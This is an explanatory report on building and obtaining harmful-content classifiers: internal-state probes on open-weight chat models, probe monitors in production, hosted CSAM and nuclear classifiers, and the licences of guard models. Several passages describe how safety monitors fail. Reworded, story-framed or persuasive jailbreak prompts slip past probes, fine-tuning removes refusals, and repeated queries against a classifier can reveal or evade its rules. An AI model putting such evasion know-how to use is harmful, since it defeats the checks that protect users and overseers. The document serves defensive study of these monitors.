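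## Extracting a classifier from inside an open-weight model

Distillation copies a model's judgements from its written verdicts, but a developer who runs an open-weight chat model can read the model's internal states instead. A model that refuses some requests and answers others must compute something that differs between the two. Extraction turns that difference into a score, usually with a probe that needs almost no extra computation. Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues found in *Targeting Alignment* (2025) that part of a model can reproduce much of its refuse-or-answer behaviour, and that the part and the whole often share weaknesses.

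### Fitting a probe

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). The developer runs labelled prompts through the model and saves the hidden vector h at one layer, often for the last token, because only that token's vector can reflect the whole prompt. The developer then fits a list of weights w and an offset b so that

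p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

is near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for harmless ones. The loss is the same cross-entropy as for hard labels in distillation, but only w and b change. For Llama 3.1 8B, that makes 4,097 numbers. A few hundred labelled prompts are enough to fit a probe, according to Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. The developer picks the layer on held-out examples and then tests the probe on a different dataset.

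Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues tried this on Mistral-7B in *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but...* (2025). Their probe had one hidden layer, so it was slightly more complex than the formula above. They trained it on WildJailbreak, a public dataset in which about half the prompts are jailbreak attempts, and checked for false alarms on exam questions.

| Detector | Unsafe prompts caught | Exam questions passed |
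|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 56% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B, asked whether the prompt is safe | 84% | 98% |
| Probe on the last token | 87% | 99% |
| Small transformer reading all tokens | 95% | 85% |

The probe outperformed Llama Guard partly because its training prompts came from the same dataset as the unsafe test prompts. The harmless exam questions were also easy to recognise. The comparison with Mistral itself is more informative. When asked, Mistral identified 84% of the unsafe prompts, yet it gave unsafe answers to about half of the test prompts. Its hidden vectors therefore contain information about harm that the model doesn't fully use in its refusals.

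Linear probes worked well from about the 15th layer, roughly halfway through the model. A developer who wants only the classification could stop running the model there.

### Refusal labels and human labels

A developer can label prompts by running them through the model and recording which ones it refuses. This costs very little, but a probe fitted to these labels copies the decisions that the lab's training produced, including the mistakes. Alternatively, people can mark which prompts break the developer's rules. A probe fitted to these human labels can disagree with the model, which it must be able to do to serve as a second check.

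Labels for whether a request is harmful and labels for whether the model refuses it mostly agree on ordinary prompts, so a probe trained on either set can learn to detect harmfulness or refusal. The result also depends on which token's hidden vector the developer reads. Chat software adds a few fixed marker tokens after the user's message to open the model's turn. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), found that hidden vectors at the last token of the request cluster by whether the request is harmful, even when the model answers it. At the last marker token, just before the reply, they cluster by whether the model will refuse.

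Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which compares the vectors at the end of a request with the average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts. It flagged 75% of persuasively worded harmful prompts that had got past the chat model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. But every prompt in that test was harmful, so a detector that flagged more of everything would also score higher.

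Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, controlled for this. They tested 15 open models on 2,248 prompts reworded to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful. They set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the chat model refused, typically 4.5%.

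| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 31% |
| Classifier that sees only the text, same training examples | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard's method, just before the reply | 44% |

The last row looks like the best option, but that detector mostly follows the model's own decision. To show this, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models, A and B, and the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the probability that A's detector scores a prompt that A refused above one that A answered. This kind of probability is called the AUROC, and 0.5 is chance. They then calculated

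Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

Π is 0 if both detectors respond only to the text, because they then rank the prompts in the same way, and a ranking that fits model A's refusals contradicts model B's. Π is positive if each detector follows its own model's decisions. On a separate set of prompts, Latent Guard's Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply.

The detector that reads just before the reply therefore inherits the model's errors. For example, Qwen3-8B declined to write a plan to "assassinate procrastination", and the detector flagged the request too. Gemma 3 answered a request for help with fake invoices, framed as fraud prevention, and the detector did not flag it.

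More human labels made probes at this position more independent but less effective. A linear probe trained on 100 examples of each class caught 8 points more harmful prompts than the model's refusals did, while one trained on 2,000 of each caught 2.5 points fewer. Training a probe at the end of the request on 2,000 examples of each class made it better than the text-only classifier at ranking persuasively worded requests, but no better at detection overall. Llama Guard 3 was a better independent check than any of the linear probes trained on human labels.

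Refusal labels can also be wrong. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching replies for stock phrases. In a check of 135 replies that the search had counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. Much of the apparent gain just before the reply therefore came from refusals and near-refusals that the search had missed. A developer copying a model's refusals should have a person or another model judge the full replies.

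A refusal probe is still useful for predicting early, and with little compute, whether the model will refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora studied open-weight models that write out their reasoning before answering, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. A probe on the first token of the reasoning predicted refusals with an AUROC of at least 0.85. A service could use such a prediction to send a request elsewhere before the model generates the rest of its reasoning.

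### Losses on unfamiliar prompts

Probes often score almost perfectly on data like their training set and then fail on other data. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on seven open models, each time with one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. The probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a different collection of harmful prompts.

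The probes had largely learned to recognize phrasing. When Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each prompt, turning "How to make a bomb" into a question about making bread, the probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the new prompts as harmless. In a follow-up on two of the datasets, paraphrasing these harmless prompts raised the figure to between 83% and 100%. The choice of training data probably contributed to the failure on HarmBench, because the harmful training prompts were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions, while HarmBench's harmful prompts are mostly instructions.

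Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a dataset that avoids this shortcut by using the same alarming words in safe and unsafe prompts ("kill a Python process" and "kill a person"). On prompt types left out of training, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a classifier given only the text. On OR-Bench, a dataset by other authors, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 and the text classifier fell to 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless requests that sound alarming, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

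The threshold didn't transfer between datasets either. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's. A developer should set the threshold on prompts from its own service, including harmless ones that sound dangerous. It should also train a simple word-count classifier on the same examples and compare it with the probe, to check whether the hidden vectors add anything.

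### Probes as production monitors

Google and Anthropic both use probes to monitor their own models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main difficulty was length. A basic linear probe averages its score over all n tokens of a prompt:

s = (1/n) Σ_j w·h_j.

In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 50 tokens contributes one part in 18,000 to that average. Using the highest token score instead solves this problem but gives a long harmless prompt many chances to cause a false alarm, and one probe of this kind flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes a weighted average within each window and uses the highest result.

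| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% |
| Selected probe, sliding window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

The selected probe was trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much. All the classifiers missed some disguised attacks. When another model rewrote the attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

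Kramár and colleagues estimate that running a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as running a language-model classifier. The probe reuses vectors the chat model has already computed, while a separate classifier has to process the whole text again. Separate guard models add 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn, according to figures collected in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026).

The cheapest accurate arrangement used the probe to decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. A small developer could copy this design with an open chat model and an open guard model.

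The first stage of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ is also a linear probe. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier, because Cunningham and colleagues found that the two pick up different signals. Adding probes reduced the compute used by their earlier two-stage design to about an eighth.

### Moving part of a model's safety training

A probe detects harmful requests but doesn't change how the model answers them. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate and move the answering behaviour itself. They started with two versions of Llama 2, the base model and the chat model Meta trained from it to be helpful and safe.

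A language model multiplies its last hidden vector h by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze the base model and added an adjustment ΔW, so the scores became (W + ΔW)h. They used distillation to fit ΔW so that the base model's next-token probabilities came close to the chat model's. They call whatever this adjustment can capture "superficial knowledge", because the adjustment changes the choice of words without changing how the earlier layers process the text.

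| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Harmful answers | Maths problems correct | Truthful, informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| Base model with adjustment | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Chat model | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |

The adjustment reproduced all of the measured safety gain but only about half of the gain in maths. The safety result also supports the idea behind probes. Because the adjustment is linear and the earlier layers didn't change, the base model's hidden vectors must already have contained enough information to distinguish these harmful requests. However, the requests were openly harmful, and the training questions came from the same benchmarks as the test questions. The benchmarks also weren't designed to measure how often the adjusted model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

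Developers can't apply ΔW directly to another model, because each model has its own hidden vectors. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted a second adjustment that takes the base model's highest token scores as its input. Models in the same family usually share a vocabulary, so these scores refer to the same tokens. An adjustment extracted from the 7-billion-parameter chat model reduced the 13-billion-parameter base model's rate of harmful answers from 80% to 0%.

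This second adjustment can also repair refusals that fine-tuning has damaged. Fine-tuning had raised the 7-billion-parameter chat model's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 96%, and the adjustment lowered it to 8%, with a loss of one point on a general knowledge test. Developers with this problem could try the same repair, but they would still need a classifier to get scores and flags.

### Which developers can use a probe

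Fitting a probe requires the model's weights. A developer who calls a closed model through a hosted service normally receives text, not hidden vectors, and the contract may also forbid extraction. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) adds that a probe can't screen a prompt before the model starts processing it, or protect a service that sends requests to several models.

A method called LADE needs slightly less access to the model because it uses output probabilities instead of hidden vectors. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that LADE is competitive with dedicated guard models and about 2.5 times as fast as Llama Guard 4. LADE still can't be used with a service that returns only text, since it needs those probabilities.

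A probe also works only with the model it was fitted to, or sometimes with a closely related one. The weights w refer to particular positions in one model's hidden vector, and the same positions in an unrelated model hold different information. Tsatsos fitted probes to four base models and applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models trained from those bases. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

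Part of the reason is geometric. If a rotation of θ were the only cause of loss, and the two classes formed equal round clouds, the probe would keep cos θ of the separation between them, or 87% at 30 degrees. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because some of the rotation lay in directions perpendicular to w, which don't affect w·h. False alarms were less stable, and the probes on those models flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming requests. A developer who updates the chat model can therefore try the old probe first, but has to test it and reset its threshold.

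*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library for running probes on live traffic. It works with vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two common tools for running open models. The probe can run before each new token and stop a response, or it can run separately and only log scores, which adds no delay. The developer chooses whether a response continues or stops if the probe takes too long.

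A developer who already runs an open-weight chat model can add a probe as a first filter with little extra computation, subject to any licence terms on derivatives of the model. A forum with no chat model would have to run one just to get its hidden vectors. Even half of Mistral-7B is about six times the size of the smallest Qwen3Guard, which the forum could download ready-made.

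## Classifiers offered only as a hosted service or to a closed group

A forum can download Qwen3Guard and run it the same day, but it can't download OpenAI's classifier for images of child sexual abuse or Anthropic's classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. OpenAI runs its classifier on its own servers and lets approved organisations send images to it. Anthropic uses its classifier on conversations with Claude and has promised to share its approach with other large labs, but has not offered them the classifier itself.

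### Why labs withhold some weights

One obstacle is that the laws which made OpenAI depend on NCMEC for abuse images would also limit anyone who downloaded the classifier. Publishing the weights might still be lawful, since they aren't images, but a small developer couldn't retrain the classifier on abuse images or check that it still worked after a change.

Open weights also help people who want to avoid detection. Someone with a copy can test an image in private, alter it and test it again until the score drops. The provider of a hosted classifier can vet the organisations that call it, limit their calls and look for repeated submissions of nearly the same image. If someone finds a way around the classifier, the provider can update it for every customer at once, but a lab can't fix or recall copies people have already downloaded.

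The rules that a weapons classifier applies may themselves be dangerous to publish. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile, gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing it with the company, according to Anthropic, but the list may still be unfit to publish. Someone with the classifier's weights could recover part of the list by varying a technical question and seeing which details raise the score.

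These arguments carry little weight for insults or spam, since anyone may keep examples of them and platforms publish their rules.

### Free services from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Moderation API is the easiest hosted classifier to get. Any developer with an OpenAI account can send it text or images for free and receive a score for each of a fixed set of harms, such as harassment and self-harm. It works best for platforms whose rules resemble OpenAI's. Inan and colleagues found that it was less accurate when they tested it under Meta's rules.

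Google chooses who may use its Content Safety API, which checks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to Google's *What is CSAM?*, the company built the API from the classifiers it uses to search its own services for new abuse images. Google has given qualifying organisations free access to its child-safety tools for over a decade.

The Google service sorts images into five levels of priority, from very low to very high. Users have to check each image themselves before acting on it. ROOST's *Google Content Safety API*, a guide to using the service with Coop, explains that Coop can therefore use the result to send an image to a reviewer but never to trigger an automatic ban. A developer can order a review queue by the five levels but can't tell from them how many abuse images sit in the lower levels, and Google publishes no model card with error rates.

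A small platform is unlikely to outgrow Google's service, which accepts up to 32 images per request and 200 requests a second, or 6,400 images a second. A platform with a million uploads a day averages about 12 a second, and it would run out of reviewers long before it reached those limits.

### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

OpenAI has said that it once checked uploads with a classifier from Thorn, a US child-safety nonprofit, to find child sexual abuse images that nobody had yet catalogued. OpenAI released its own classifier on 16 November 2026, as it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

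Access is free to approved organisations, and Coop provides the software for the reviewing and reporting that OpenAI requires. An organisation first has to register with NCMEC and get credentials for its reporting system, according to ROOST's *NCMEC Reporting*. Coop then compares each upload with hashes (digital fingerprints) of known abuse images. New images won't match any hash, so Coop can send them to a classifier. ROOST says suspected abuse goes to a separate queue that only administrators, moderator managers and child-safety moderators can open. A reviewer decides whether the image shows abuse, and Coop helps file the report.

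OpenAI's classifier returns a score for how likely an image is to show child sexual abuse and a separate signal for whether the abuse image may be AI-generated. Reviewers can use the AI signal to decide what to look at first, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). A photograph may show a child who is in danger now, so a platform might reasonably review photographs before generated images. But if the classifier mistakes a photograph for a generated image, that child's case could wait too long. A platform should therefore use the AI signal only to order the queue and never to remove an image from it.

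OpenAI's model card (2026) also covers signals for severe subcategories of abuse. OpenAI calls these signals internal, so approved organisations probably don't receive them.

### What the tests measured

OpenAI tested the classifier offline, on labelled images from past NCMEC cases, and online, on images uploaded by users. Three early partners also tried it: fal, which hosts image and video generators; invideo AI, which makes a video generator; and SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools. Newsroom America reports the partners' results.

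| Test | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, offline | 61.3% of abuse images tagged "Black" caught; 84.5–90.3% for other racial groups | Recall by group |
| OpenAI, online | 48% fewer flags than the existing tool, about as many abuse images found | Reviewers' workload |
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse images | Precision at a high threshold |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | Action taken after review |
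| SafetyKit | 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children caught | Recall for one kind of image |

A developer can't combine these figures into a single score. SafetyKit's figure doesn't measure how many harmless drawings the classifier flagged. The invideo AI figure isn't quite precision either, because a reviewer might confirm a violation without banning the user.

The online test used images from ChatGPT, so the 48% saving may not hold on a dating app or a family photo service. Reviewers look only at images a tool has flagged, so the test also can't count abuse images that both tools missed. Finding "about as many" images as the old tool doesn't show that the new one finds most of them. The offline test can measure missed images because NCMEC's records identify which images show abuse.

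Precision depends heavily on how common abuse images are on the platform. If π is the share of uploads that show abuse, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

odds that a flag is right = π/(1 − π) × r/f.

At fal, the odds were about 72 to 28, or 2.6 to 1. If abuse images were a tenth as common on another platform with the same threshold, r and f, the odds would fall to about 0.26 to 1, and only about 20% of flags would be right. If they were a hundredth as common, about 2.5% of flags would be right. These estimates are rough, because f also varies with the kind of harmless images people upload, and some of fal's unconfirmed flags may have been abuse images that were already known. Even so, fal's 72% is a poor basis for planning a small forum's staffing.

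### Outside views of the model card

Rodriguez and colleagues regard the card as an advance because OpenAI gives enough detail on the trade-off between precision and recall for a safety team to choose a threshold and plan its reviews. They are most concerned that, by OpenAI's figures, the classifier missed abuse images tagged "Black" 2.5 to 4 times as often as those in the other racial groups. A platform could lower its threshold to catch more of these images, but it would get more false flags across all its users.

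The figures don't show whether the gap comes from skin tone, too few training examples or other differences between the images. The tags follow US racial categories, which, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, don't measure physical appearance. The gap applies to NCMEC's data, and a classifier trained on another collection, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, might have different weaknesses.

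ROOST adds that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. A platform that submits individual video frames would be using the classifier in a way that hasn't been tested.

All of these results come from OpenAI or its launch partners. OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has started a research project, led by Rebecca Portnoff, on the accuracy of tools that detect abuse images.

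### The nuclear classifier and Anthropic's other weapons safeguards

Anthropic announced the nuclear classifier in August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). NNSA staff had spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Claude, and the list of warning signs drew on that work. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. The agency checked the classifier's scores against the expected labels, then Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. Using generated prompts protected both the agency's secrets and Anthropic users' conversations.

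In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its verdicts were right. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed made up 3.8% of the whole set. About 73% of the prompts (3.8 / 5.2) were therefore harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of those 80, so the result is weak evidence about the false positive rate in use.

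The classifier produced false positives when Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic corrected these mistakes by having a model summarise several flagged conversations together, which gave the model more context. A developer who obtained the classifier would need a similar step. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic staff who were testing Claude and didn't know the classifier was running.

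Anthropic said in 2025 that it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models. It hoped any AI developer could use the partnership as a blueprint to build similar safeguards with the NNSA. But a startup is unlikely to get a year of the agency's time. The Forum's work on nuclear security was still at an early stage in January 2026, when the group described uncertainty about which safeguards AI companies should develop.

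Anthropic's biological and chemical classifiers, the Constitutional Classifiers described earlier, are also closed. Anthropic has described using classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen and more powerful ones that search for jailbreak attempts afterwards. It lets some users access its models without these restrictions, but this doesn't allow developers to use the classifiers with other models.

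In 2026, a smaller developer can apply to use OpenAI's and Google's classifiers for abuse images, but there appears to be no public way to apply for Anthropic's weapons classifiers. A developer who builds on Claude benefits from whatever checks Anthropic runs on that traffic, but can't send Anthropic the output of an open-weight model for classification.

### Hosted access compared with downloaded weights

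A downloaded classifier can check private messages without sending them to another company. A hosted service can reduce this exposure but not remove it. To use the hosted classifier that Hive offers with Thorn, a developer must send each image to Hive. Hive then converts the image into a list of numbers, deletes the original and classifies the numbers, according to its documentation, *CSAM Detection*.

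The provider of a hosted classifier can also change its terms, start charging or close the service, while a downloaded copy keeps working. A platform can limit this risk by preparing an alternative. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists several, including Thorn's Safer, Google's service and Image Intercept, a tool from the UK's Internet Watch Foundation that eligible small businesses can use to match known abuse images.

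Unannounced changes are harder to guard against. If a provider updates its model without changing the name, the same threshold may flag a different share of content. A developer can detect this for most harms by submitting the same labelled examples every month, but not for child abuse images, because it isn't allowed to keep them. It can track the scores of a fixed set of harmless images and the share of flags that reviewers confirm, but neither will show that the classifier has started to miss more abuse. Customers therefore depend on the provider to announce updates, and should ask whether they can stay on a fixed version.

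Hosted services usually cost a small developer less, though reviewers' time costs the same either way. OpenAI and Google charge nothing for the services described here, whereas OpenAI warns that the time and computing its downloadable gpt-oss-safeguard needs make it hard to run on all of a platform's content.

Independent researchers can examine a downloaded model more closely than a hosted one. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) found that three widely used classifiers for sexual and other unsuitable images wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. The researchers looked for the causes by mapping which pixels had influenced each result, which is usually much easier with the weights. But most researchers couldn't measure the recall of a classifier for child abuse images even if they had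 its weights, because they would still need lawful access to such images. A benchmark run by an organisation with that access would help outsiders scrutinise these classifiers more than releasing the weights would.

### Whether labs should release more

Supporters of wider release can cite ROOST's claim that a small group of companies sends the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. ROOST argues that many of these providers want to help but lack the tools. Platforms whose applications for access are rejected, or that can't send users' images elsewhere, could run a classifier with open weights. For weapons, supporters can argue that people whom Claude's classifiers block can turn to a service that runs an open-weight model without comparable checks.

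The case against releasing a classifier's weights is that release would help people trying to evade the classifier as well as platforms, and that nobody could reverse it. A platform with its own copy could also act on the scores without human review and ban people over family photographs. Releasing the weights would not help against someone who runs an open-weight chat model at home, since that person can leave the classifier out.

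The case against releasing the weights seems stronger for classifiers that detect abuse images. A responsible platform needs reviewers and a way to report abuse whether or not it has the weights, so OpenAI's conditions exclude few platforms that could use the classifier well. Better documentation, notice of updates and independent testing would help these platforms more than being able to download the classifier.

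The risk of exposing weapons knowledge is a good reason to withhold Anthropic's weights, but a weaker reason to refuse vetted developers a hosted check. A hosted check would carry its own risks, because Anthropic would receive conversations from other companies' users and a dishonest customer could work out some of the rules through repeated queries. Limits on calls would reduce the second risk, as they do for images. Without a hosted check, a smaller developer can still use Anthropic's published training method, but it would have to write the nuclear rules without the NNSA's list.

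## Licences of open classifiers and the duties they leave with the user

A developer who downloads a classifier accepts a licence, often just by using the model. The licence permits things that the owner's rights might otherwise prevent, such as copying, changing and passing on the weights. It usually comes with conditions, and a developer who breaks them can lose the permission.

Before building on a classifier, a business should check whether the licence allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, and training other models on the outputs. It should also check which restrictions it has to pass on to its customers and what would end the licence.

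OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, which Mistral AI released in August 2026, both use Apache 2.0. Llama Guard 4 uses Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025). Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* apply to a list of older Gemma models and anything developers make from them, so they should cover ShieldGemma, which Google built on Gemma 2. NVIDIA has used several licences, and its newest guard uses OpenMDW-1.1, which the Linux Foundation wrote for AI models. Many research datasets and some research models use CC BY-NC 4.0, a non-commercial licence from Creative Commons.

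| Licence | Commercial use | Modifying and sharing | Training on outputs | Restrictions passed on | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes, with the licence, notices and a record of changes | Not mentioned | None on use | A patent suit over the model ends the patent rights |
| Llama 4 | Yes, up to 700 million monthly users | Yes, with the licence and "Built with Llama" | Yes, but a distributed model's name must start with "Llama" | Acceptable use policy | Breach, or a suit claiming that Llama infringes the user's rights |
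| Gemma terms | Yes | Yes, with the terms and notices | Yes, but the new model may fall under the same terms | Prohibited use policy, as a binding contract term | Breach |
| NVIDIA Open Model License (2025) | Yes | Yes, with the licence and a notice | Yes, for most models | NVIDIA's ethics terms | Removing a guardrail without a similar replacement, or a patent or copyright suit |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | Yes | Yes, with the licence and notices | Yes, without restriction | None on use | A patent or copyright suit over the model, except in response to one |
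| CC BY-NC 4.0 | No | Yes, non-commercially and with credit | Not mentioned | Non-commercial use only | Breach, though the rights return if the user fixes it within 30 days of discovering it |

### Apache 2.0 and OpenAI's usage policy

Under Apache 2.0, a company can fine-tune a classifier, sell the result and keep the modified weights private. Contributors to the model license only their own patents, so an unrelated company could still hold a patent that the model infringes. OpenAI therefore overstates the protection when it advertises the licence as free of "patent risk".

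Under OpenAI's short, separate *USAGE POLICY*, anyone who uses the model agrees to comply with all applicable law. The text names only gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI applies the policy to its classifiers too. The policy adds little, because companies have to obey the law anyway, and it doesn't require developers to impose anything on their customers. OpenAI probably couldn't withdraw the Apache licence from someone who broke the policy, because Apache 2.0 gives no such ground for termination.

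Other labs are also moving towards Apache 2.0. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the licence for that model family and presented it as a relief from "prescriptive terms of service". Zentropi's CoPE-B-A4B builds on Gemma 4, so it avoids the older Gemma terms. Meta chose Apache 2.0 for a general-purpose model in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Neither change relaxes the terms of the classifiers that Google and Meta had already released.

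### Meta's licence and the exclusion of EU companies

To download Llama Guard 4 from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, a developer must give a full legal name, date of birth and organisation. The licence's limit of 700 million monthly users is based on users in the month before Llama 4's release, so it affects only a few very large companies.

The naming rule affects many more developers. If a company trains a small student model on labels from a Llama classifier, as Cruz Filho and colleagues did with Llama Guard 3, and then distributes the student, the student's name must begin with "Llama", even if it contains no Llama weights. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms this reading and adds that such a student doesn't need the "Built with Llama" label. The rule dates from Llama 3.1. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited training other models on the outputs, so they may also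 rule out using the first Llama Guard, which Meta built on Llama 2, as a teacher.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits many uses, including military applications and the operation of critical infrastructure. An electricity company could still screen its customer-service chatbot with Llama Guard, because the policy restricts activities, not types of company.

The policy also contains an EU exclusion for Llama 4's multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Meta doesn't grant the licence's basic rights for these models to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies whose principal place of business is there. A lawyer who read only the licence could miss this, because the exclusion is at the end of the separate use policy.

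The Llama 4 licence's EU exclusion for multimodal models very probably applies to Llama Guard 4. Meta distributes the classifier under that licence, made it from Llama 4 Scout and calls it "natively multimodal". The documentation for its predecessor, Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, explicitly states the equivalent exclusion for Llama 3.2's multimodal models. However, Meta's FAQ doesn't mention Llama Guard, and the Llama Guard 4 documentation doesn't repeat the warning. An EU company could ask Meta for written confirmation or permission, but it shouldn't treat the missing warning as a grant of rights. Using the classifier only on text wouldn't avoid the exclusion, because it depends on the type of model and not on how the developer uses it.

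The exclusion covers only the EU, so companies based in the UK, Norway or Switzerland can use the model. A US company can let developers in its Berlin office work on the model and can sell the finished product in Europe. End users in the EU may use products that contain it. But a German parent company can't get around the exclusion by setting up a US subsidiary and doing the work in Germany, because Meta bars EU affiliates from taking part in development or distribution.

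### Google's terms and NVIDIA's several licences

The main difference between the Gemma terms and Apache 2.0 is that a developer who distributes a Gemma model or a derivative must include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable provision in its own customer contract. Offering the model's functions through a hosted service counts as distribution, so this duty applies even if a company keeps the weights on its own servers.

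The terms also cover models that contain no Gemma weights. A model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma counts as a derivative. A student model that copies ShieldGemma's classifications fits this definition well. The case is less clear for a classifier trained on example prompts that Gemma wrote and people labelled, because it isn't meant to behave like Gemma.

Google reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. Remote restriction would be hard if the model runs on a company's own server, but Google can also terminate the licence after a breach, and the company would then have to delete the original model and any derivatives it has made. Google can change its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, so a company that ships a derivative has to keep checking it.

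NVIDIA's 2025 licence automatically ends a user's rights if the user weakens a safety guardrail in the model without a substantially similar replacement suited to the use. The clause seems to target people who remove a chat model's refusals, and it fits safety classifiers awkwardly. A legal-aid service that retrained a classifier to stop flagging legal advice could argue that the new version was an appropriate replacement, but the wording leaves some doubt. A newer NVIDIA agreement (2026) drops the clause and makes the licence irrevocable, except that it still ends if the user brings a patent or copyright suit over the model or its outputs.

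OpenMDW is simpler still. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) submitted version 1.1 on behalf of the Linux Foundation to the Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences, and reported that NVIDIA had already used the licence for 19 models. The licence explicitly leaves outputs unrestricted, but it makes the user solely responsible for clearing any rights that others hold in the model materials. Chestek, an open-source lawyer, objected in *For Approval* that a user could lose a whole business for failing at "an impossible task". Chestek probably meant this clause, since no small company can trace the owners of everything in a training set.

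The terms can also depend on where a developer gets the model. NVIDIA offers a copy of Llama Guard 4 under both Meta's licence and the NVIDIA Community Model License. The NVIDIA licence requires written approval from NVIDIA to use the outputs to develop other AI models, except NVIDIA's own models and their derivatives. A developer who labels training data with this copy is therefore under a restriction that doesn't apply to Meta's copy.

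### Base models, training data and copyright

A classifier can come under several sets of terms at once. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter guard that NVIDIA fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 3. NVIDIA licenses the guard under OpenMDW-1.1, but Google's stricter Gemma terms also apply because of the base model. OpenMDW alone would let a developer train a student model on the guard's verdicts and share it freely. Under the Gemma terms, the student model could count as a derivative, and Google's restrictions would then apply to it too.

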